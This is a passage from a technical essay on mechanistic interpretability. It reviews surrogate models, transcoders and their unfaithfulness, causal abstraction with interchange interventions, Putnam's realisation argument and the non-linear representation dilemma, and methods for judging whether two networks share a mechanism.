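| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap mostly disappears among questions with the same answer, and it reverses among questions that both models answer correctly. Attributions change little because they are differences between two scores for the same question, so any constant offset between "true" and "false" questions cancels out. Part of the reversal comes from keeping only correct answers, which narrows the range of log-odds and so tends to lower r².

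The two headline figures are therefore not on a common scale, so we can conclude little from the difference between them. Attribution fidelity is more informative on its own. Even when both models answer correctly, one model's attributions explain only a little over half of the variation in the other's.

### Attention and other internal signals

Chlenski and colleagues could measure the internal values of only five of the models, the four Qwen models and the smallest Llama. Attention looked very similar in all five, with a median r² of 0.904 between models for the average attention each sentence received. But one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another's attributions, with an r² of 0.002.

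This comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or "false". If we ignore the direction of the effect, r² rises to about 0.20. Part of that comes from the question, which receives a lot of attention and has large effects. For sentences in the passage alone, r² is about 0.14. Attention therefore roughly indicates how much a sentence matters, but not which way it pushes the answer.

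The models' internal reactions to a deletion agreed much more in size (0.843) than in how far they pointed towards "true" or "false" (0.201). Much of the agreement in size comes from the instructions, because deleting them disturbs every model. For passage sentences, the agreement falls to 0.599, but the size of one model's internal reaction still accounted for 42.5 percent of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

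### Explaining GPT-4o with Qwen

An open model can be a good guide to a closed one on some prompts and a poor guide on others. Chlenski and colleagues tried to identify the prompts on which Qwen 2.5-14B is a good guide to GPT-4o, using Qwen alone. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most affected Qwen's answer also most affected GPT-4o's 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the other prompts. Guessing would have identified GPT-4o's sentence 29 percent of the time in the top third, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified it 63 percent of the time. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence did not help.

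The method works best when the answer is "true", because one sentence often states it. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage never mentions, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. The method also works badly for mistakes that the surrogate doesn't share, which are the ones an auditor would most want to explain. Across the six hosted models, when the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two agreed on the most important sentence in only 40 to 49 percent of the top third.

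Three other benchmarks gave broadly similar results. Across all the tests, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons, although these comparisons pool different correct answers, as the headline figures do. All the tasks have a fixed set of answers, so the results may be weak evidence about open-ended writing. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 models, whose probabilities aren't available, and the models they tested are much less capable than those of late 2026.

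Attributions also describe the effects of inputs, not of internal parts. The two small networks that compute |x| in different ways would have perfect attribution fidelity, because changing x always has the same effect on both. Models with high attribution fidelity can therefore have different mechanisms. When fidelity is low, the models behave differently on altered prompts, so their agreement on the original prompts covered only a narrow range of inputs.

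### Replacement models

A surrogate that copies a network one layer at a time should stay closer to the network's mechanism. Each transformer layer usually has an attention step followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose hidden units researchers call neurons. The MLP takes a list of numbers for each token and adds its output to that list for later layers to use. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

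A transcoder is a more readable substitute for an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In its simplest form, a transcoder reads the MLP's input x and predicts its output y in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_in x + b)

ŷ = W_out f

The entries of f are the transcoder's features. There are usually many more of them than there are neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

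‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A person can then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents. Swapping the MLPs in a network for transcoders produces a replacement model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder for two Anthropic models. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they chose tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Small errors accumulate in the replacement model because each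 layer receives the imperfect outputs of the layers before it.

Later replacements have sometimes matched the original model more closely, though on different tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, on prompts from its own study of memory. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The new pictures kept the composition and style of the originals, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed.

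To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct each layer by adding the difference between the original's output and the transcoder's on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the correction would produce it however badly the transcoder worked.

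Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the mechanism by making the same internal change in the original model and in its local replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The match became much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

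A researcher can also find a feature in the replacement and then test it in the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used transcoders to study how training a language model to reason changes it, and found features that seemed to cause hesitation. Removing them from the replacement shortened its responses by more than half. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its responses, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This result supports the claim about hesitation even if the rest of the replacement is not faithful to the original.

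### A feature for one repeated input

A transcoder can match its training data and still compute the outputs differently than the original network does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with the absolute value function. The original network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) separately for each number in a list. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns almost exactly the original's parts, with one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

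Olah then repeated one list in the training data, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros everywhere else. The original model treats this list like any other. But when the list made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder memorised it by learning a special feature that is active on this list and produces the whole output at once. Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

The penalty for active features explains why. With the ordinary features, the repeated list activates three of them, one for each 1. With a datapoint feature, it activates only one. A simple version of such a feature is

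ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

which is 1 on the repeated list. It is zero if any of the three numbers is zero or negative, so it stays off for most other lists. If its value is added to the first three outputs and the ordinary features stay off, the answer is exactly right. In Olah's experiment, the ordinary features for these three numbers did shift so that they stayed off for the repeated list.

Memorising a list reduces the total penalty on active features more if the list comes up often and the penalty per feature is high. Olah varied the list's frequency and the penalty's strength, and found that their product determined whether a datapoint feature formed. If the list is rare or the penalty is weak, the reduction is too small to matter.

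### Matching the slopes

The datapoint feature gives itself away when the input changes slightly:

| First three inputs | Original's outputs | Outputs with the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In the original, each output depends only on its own input, but with the datapoint feature, every output depends on all three inputs. The Jacobian is a table showing how strongly a small change in each input affects each output. For these three inputs and outputs, the original's Jacobian at the repeated list has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the datapoint feature's Jacobian has 1s everywhere.

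Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared differences between the two tables to the quantity that training reduces. In this example, the datapoint feature would add 6 to the penalty and the ordinary features would add nothing. Comparing full tables for a large layer would take an enormous amount of computation. A method that needs less picks a random direction, measures how fast each model's outputs change in that direction, and penalises the difference. Averaged over many random directions, this penalty is proportional to the full one.

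The method removed the datapoint feature from the toy model, although the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah also warns of a loophole in which a transcoder learns features that have steep slopes but are barely active. For example, ReLU(1000x − 999.999) is only 0.001 at x = 1, but its slope there is 1000. With an output weight of 0.001, it would add 1 to the slope and only a millionth to the output. A transcoder could use such features to correct its slopes while adding almost nothing to its penalty for active features, unless that penalty were nearly as large for a barely active feature as for a strongly active one.

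A perfect match may not be desirable. Real networks probably represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps to represent several. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, those neurons will also respond slightly to changes unrelated to that feature. A readable substitute should leave out these side effects, so its Jacobian should differ somewhat from the original's.

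Olah describes the note as very preliminary. It proves that a transcoder can be unfaithful even to a very simple network, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still lists Jacobian matching as a proposed solution.

### Transcoders in real language models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the slopes (Jacobians) of transcoders for real language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. This number alone doesn't prove that the transcoder is unfaithful, because the side effects that Olah describes might keep even a faithful transcoder below 1.

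The similarity comes largely from transcoder features that nearly copy a single neuron, with similar input and output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. By themselves, they matched the MLP's slopes as well as the whole transcoder did, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. Neuron features are a minority of a transcoder's features, but they account for more than half of all activity in the later layers of the Gemma models.

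If a transcoder's features matched the real parts of the MLP, training it again from different random starting weights should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had barely changed from their random starting weights.

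The MLP's own neurons made a surprisingly good surrogate. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a simple linear correction for their combined output. This surrogate reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the language model's predictions closer to the original ones. Evidently, some of what the transcoder learned to reproduce had little effect on the predictions.

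Transcoders can detect phrases that single neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase. For about 76 percent of the phrases, the text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. They are unsure whether the language model represents the phrases this way. Their measure of faithfulness covers only local slopes, not the effects of larger interventions.

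*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a more favourable result, from a test model whose true features are known. The output directions of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a layer's values instead of predicting its output from its input, scored 0.465. Transcoders can recover a good part of a mechanism, at least in a model built for testing.

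Different training may also help. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature near the input weights of a neuron instead of at random, the share of features that stayed fairly close to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. This makes the features easier to relate to the original's parts, but they may not combine the way those parts do. Another option is to change the form of the substitute, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues do in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, though their method is still in development.

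### Skipped steps

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder cannot work very differently from the original model, because it has to predict the correct values after every layer. If two sorting programs had the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders can differ more, because a feature in an early layer can write the results of later layers directly.

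A network with two layers is enough to show the problem. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1. It outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The first layer has four neurons:

- ReLU(a − b − 1)
- ReLU(b − a − 1)
- ReLU(c − d − 1)
- ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. The last two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 only if both pairs differ.

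Only four of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, so a cross-layer transcoder can memorise them. For example, the feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. This feature can write both the first layer's values and the final answer, so it replaces three neurons when it is active. Three more features handle the other inputs that give 1. The final answer is 0 for the remaining 12 inputs, so the second layer needs no features.

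Training produces this kind of shortcut if the penalty for active features is strong enough. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced all the network's values for all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept the intermediate step, because only the second layer's transcoder could write the final answer.

The original model and the cross-layer transcoder respond differently to a change in an intermediate value. With the inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, two of the first-layer neurons are 1. Setting one of them to zero in the original makes its second neuron compute ReLU(1 − 1), and the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, changing the intermediate value has no effect on the answer.

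The usual penalty encourages these shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues combine a feature's output weights for all layers into one vector and base the penalty on its length. A feature that writes to four layers with strength 1 has a vector of length √4 = 2, whereas four features that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage, but in one informal trial on Qwen 3 models it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. Designers could also prevent the longest jumps by allowing each feature to write only to the next few layers.

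Cross-layer transcoders are partly designed to skip layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed seven steps in a row that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer, which made the explanation much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version lost this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the shorter explanation is unfaithful. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely supports the method, but its results also hint that these substitutes may divide a computation differently from the original model.

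Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the problem in cross-layer transcoders for two small language models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the connections across layers may not be faithful, but call the evidence preliminary. The same pattern could also appear if the connections are faithful, because a feature that the original model really does compute over several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

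## Is matching a network's internal states enough to reveal its mechanism?

The cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step reproduced every value in the network it copied, but changing one of those values had no effect on its answer. It would fail a stricter standard, under which each internal variable of the surrogate should correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable should have the same effect on the answer as changing that part. An algorithm that meets this standard is a causal abstraction of the network.

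### Swapping values between runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an example from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If the objects are a, b, c and d, one algorithm for the task has three steps:

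1. P is true if a and b are the same.
2. Q is true if c and d are the same.
3. The answer is yes if P and Q are both true or both false.

Each step is an XNOR, the logical operation that gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small ReLU network by hand so that it performs this task on inputs of 0 and 1. The four units in its first layer are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). The first two add up to |a − b|, just as the units of network A add up to |x|. Their sum, p, is 0 if a and b are the same and 1 if they differ. The sum of the other two, q, does the same for c and d. The later layers then compute

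ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

which is 0 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no". (The minus sign matters. With a weight of +0.99, the network would wrongly answer "no" when both pairs differ.) The variable P corresponds to the first two units and is true when their values are equal, and Q corresponds to the other two units in the same way.

An interchange intervention tests this correspondence. A researcher runs the network on one input, records some of its internal values and copies them into a run on another input. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is "yes". For the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two units have the values 1 and 0. Copying these values into the run on 1, 1, 0, 0 makes p equal to 1 while q stays at 0, so the answer changes to "no". In the algorithm, the same swap makes P false while Q stays true, which also changes the answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy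 is the percentage of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The test can distinguish networks A and B even though their outputs are identical. One algorithm for |x| computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), then adds them. Suppose x is 3 and we replace ReLU(x) with its value when x is 1. The algorithm now gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the same swap in A also gives 1. In B, the only hidden unit is ReLU(2x), and replacing its value of 6 with 2 gives 2 − 3 = −1. The algorithm therefore describes A's units but not B's.

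### New coordinates for a layer

In a trained network, each variable is usually spread over many neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues studied a network trained to compare pairs, they could not match the variables P and Q to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the layer's coordinates, which made each new coordinate a weighted sum of the neurons' values.

An alignment map is a function that translates a network's internal values into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. It has to be reversible because, to intervene, a researcher translates the values, swaps one of the new coordinates and translates the result back into values for the neurons.

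Even a simple alignment map can change whether network B counts as implementing A's algorithm. B computes its output from two values, the hidden unit h = ReLU(2x) and the input x itself. The map converts these to the coordinates h/2 and h/2 − x, which equal ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and B's output, h − x, is their sum. When x = 3, the coordinates are 3 and 0. Changing the 3 to 1 corresponds to setting h = 2 and x = 1, so B outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also works. B therefore implements A's algorithm if an intervention may change h and x together, but not if it may change only h.

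This may be a reasonable conclusion about B, since the new coordinates are easy to compute and both networks add a positive part to a negative part. But then a claim about mechanism depends on which alignment maps researchers accept.

### Putnam's realisation theorem

Putnam's theorem about internal states, in the appendix to *Representation and Reality*, raises a similar problem in philosophy. Giunti (2017) quotes it in *What is a physical realization*: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton".

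A cup of cooling tea can illustrate the proof. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, "on" and "off", once a minute. The tea keeps cooling, so it never returns to an earlier temperature. We can call its temperatures in the first, third and fifth minutes "on", and those in the second, fourth and sixth "off". The tea then goes through the same states as the automaton, in the same order. With different labels, we could match the tea to any other sequence of states. Putnam argued that outside influences constantly change ordinary open systems, so they never repeat a state exactly, and this labeling method works for all of them.

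David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping fits only what the system actually did, whereas an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened otherwise. Under the automaton's rule, "off" always leads to "on", but the tea would have stayed "off" if someone had kept it at its second-minute temperature on a hotplate. Chalmers therefore required an implementation to support counterfactuals, meaning that the system would follow the automaton's rules from any of its states and for any input.

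Counterfactuals alone do not solve the problem for automata without inputs. Chalmers showed that any system with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings would still implement every such automaton. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do. A cup of tea is very unlikely to meet these requirements for any interesting computation.

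Causal abstraction appears to satisfy Chalmers's requirements, because each interchange intervention tests a counterfactual and each variable has its own coordinate. However, a coordinate created by an alignment map may be a strange "part" of a network.

### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that Putnam's problem returns if researchers accept every reversible alignment map. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

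- It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce exactly the same values in a layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some set of values in that layer would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
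- The network solves the task.

The interventions in the theorem only copy values that some input, possibly with earlier interventions, would produce. Researchers usually impose the same limit in their experiments.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. At each layer, every listed input produces a point in a continuous space. The map gives these points new coordinates, chosen so that no two points share a value in any coordinate. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the point and work out all the algorithm's variables up to that layer. This covers runs without interventions.

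An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different runs. In the task with two pairs, the coordinate for P might come from the input 1, 0, 0, 0 and all the others from 1, 1, 0, 0. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any values that are not already in use. The mixture determines the algorithm's answer, which is "no" here, so the map translates it into values from which the network's later layers also answer "no". The third assumption guarantees that such values exist, and because networks are continuous, they fill a whole region with enough room for every mixture on the list.

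The network passes every test, but only because the map computes the algorithm's answer and then finds values that make the network output it. This resembles Block's conversation machine, whose programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, but the proof ignores rounding. On a real computer, a 16-bit coordinate has only 65,536 possible values, so it cannot identify every possible text. The third assumption can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, although this seems rare. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it.

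### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the alignment map until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. They compared maps that left the neurons unchanged, linear maps that could only rotate or reflect a layer's coordinates, and non-linear maps that were themselves reversible neural networks.

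One task was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, a language model should predict "Juana" as the next word. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent at every model size when the weights were still random.

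A model with random weights cannot do this task, so the algorithm cannot describe how the model does it, and the map must have supplied the missing ability. Such a model also breaks the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, so its score did not reflect this learning. Maps with one or two layers, however, reached 100 percent only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. The complexity of the map needed may therefore be better evidence about a network than the highest score any map can achieve.

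The results were similar for the task with two pairs, which Sutter and colleagues call hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that P and Q are mainly present in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even networks with random weights scored over 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

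One algorithm for this task did fail. It copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 percent. They think their maps were too small to represent the complicated function in the proof. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the maps are strikingly difficult to find, which is true for this algorithm but not for the others.

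In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. Algorithm 1 checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Algorithm 2 checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, then answers "yes" only if both checks succeed.

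| Algorithm the network learned | Accuracy for that algorithm, linear map | Accuracy for the other algorithm, linear map | Difference with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | about 100% | about 75% | almost none |
| Algorithm 2 | about 100% | about 65% | none |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two algorithms. The scores came from examples not used to train the maps, so memorisation alone cannot explain them.

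### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

If very flexible maps were the whole problem, simple ones would solve it. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations with very simple maps. They were studying identifiability, which in this context means that the evidence singles out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this with simpler logical operations:

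- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, and Méloux and colleagues tried both of the strategies that researchers commonly use.

One strategy first looks for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The researcher then works out which logical operation each neuron performs by treating some of its values as 0 and others as 1. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

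The other strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for this network. Both achieved 100 percent accuracy, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, and both could be true if the network does the same work twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. Still, two different algorithms passed a test meant to show which one the network uses.

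The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the strategy that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical operations at once, they found fewer explanations for each operation, at least up to four operations. A language model performs far more tasks, so its internal structure might be more tightly constrained. But it also has far more neurons, and nobody can search it exhaustively to check.

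Méloux and colleagues tested one network of a more realistic size, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues found that even choosing the circuit with the fewest parts left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. But an explanation that works is not enough for someone who wants to know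 which steps the network carries out.

### Accepting only simple maps

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues is to accept only linear alignment maps. A linear map is too simple to compute most algorithms by itself, so a high score is more likely to reflect the network. Linear maps also gave the right result in the experiment with three pairs. Geiger and colleagues add, as neuroscientists do when justifying linear methods, that the later parts of a system can easily use information available in linear form.

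A network need not store its variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so no linear map could separate the positions. A researcher who accepted only linear maps would miss this mechanism. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large language model stores non-linearly, but almost all the research they cite had looked only for variables stored linearly.

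Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss real mechanisms, while unrestricted maps find mechanisms that are not there, and no principle determines where to draw the line. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are small models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. A complex probe can learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Nobody fully solved that problem, but it helped to check how well a probe could do by memorising. Researchers can similarly train the same type of alignment map on a copy of the network with random weights. If that map scores just as well, the original result is not evidence about what the network has learned.

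In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, even a linear map scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task too. Restricting the maps makes it less likely that an explanation describes the map rather than the network, but several explanations may remain, as they did with Méloux and colleagues' maps, which were already simple.

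### Testing explanations on new kinds of input

Geiger and colleagues prefer not to restrict the definition. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map can fit to it, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that only some of these algorithms explain anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untested inputs.

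They illustrate this with a second circuit for the two-pair task. It has two internal variables. D₁ is true if a and b are the same, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step. The circuit never checks c and d separately, but a reversible map can recover Q, because Q is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. To make P false, the researcher has to set D₁ to false and also rewrite D₂ so that it checks whether c and d differ. This circuit implements the three-step algorithm in the minimal sense.

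The difference would matter if the task changed. Suppose a child who has learned to compare shapes and faces then sees a pair of arrows. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, they only have to judge whether the arrows point the same way, and can use the result in the same final step as before. If the child computes the whole answer at once, as the second circuit does, we have no reason to expect them to succeed with arrows. In that case, the three-step algorithm would fit the child's earlier answers but poorly predict their answers about arrows.

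Sutter and colleagues' own results support this approach. Their main experiment on indirect object identification used the same names in the training and test sentences. When they tested on new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the Pythia model that had random weights. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked fairly well. Testing on new names distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, even with a very flexible map.

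However, the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples. In the experiment with three pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps on new examples, but these came from the same source as the training examples, and the non-linear maps still scored as well for the wrong algorithm as for the right one. They did not report a test with a different kind of input for that task. It is also hard to know in advance which changes will expose a bad explanation.

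Geiger and colleagues cite work on a language model that judged whether a price fell between two numbers. Researchers used linear maps to find variables in the model, and those variables helped predict whether it would still succeed when an irrelevant detail of the task changed, such as the currency. This is useful evidence that the variables are part of the model's mechanism. But if two algorithms make the same predictions for every input and every intervention that anyone tries, their predictive success gives no reason to choose one over the other.

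### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. They call this interpretive equivalence. Since one algorithm can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many algorithms, they compare whole families of networks. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

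Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use a sample. They make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its performance on the task. They then take two variants of one model and one variant of the other, and check which are more alike inside. Their measure of likeness is how well a linear formula can convert one model's internal values into the other's. If r is the share of comparisons in which the two variants of the same model are more alike, the score, which they call congruity, is

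1 − |2r − 1|

If the models work the same way, variants of the same model should be the closer pair only about half the time, so r is 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, r is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

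Sun and Toneva then tested models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models had higher congruity with some GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights matched each other, which suggests that researchers could study the smaller one to learn how the larger one does this task.

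This is better evidence than similar outputs that one model can stand in for another, but it depends on some of the disputed assumptions. To make the variants, researchers must first decide which components matter for the task, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that many answers may be equally good. The similarity measure is linear, so it could miss a match between models that store the same variables in different non-linear ways. Sun and Toneva also cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a limit on their own definition. If every alignment map were acceptable, every network would implement every interpretation, and all interpretations would count as equivalent.

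High congruity also doesn't reveal the mechanism the two models share. After matching a large model to a small one, researchers still have to work out how the small one performs the task, and several incompatible explanations may pass all their tests.

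## Where does Putnam's distinction break down for neural networks?

Putnam was thinking of brains when he separated simulation from perspicuous representation. Engineers can copy a neural network and take it apart unit by unit, which nobody can do with a brain. Theorems and experiments since 2019 also connect prediction, mechanism and understanding more closely than his argument suggests.

### An exact copy that explains nothing

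Running a network's weights on a second computer simulates the network exactly, apart from rounding. The copy also contains the mechanism, since setting a unit to zero has the same effect in the copy as in the original. Putnam's finite set of rules, by contrast, was only approximate and had no units to change.

Copying a network with known weights reproduces both its behavior and its mechanism. But a researcher who cannot understand the network cannot understand the copy either, so a surrogate is only worth having if it is shorter, takes less compute to run, or is clearer than the network.

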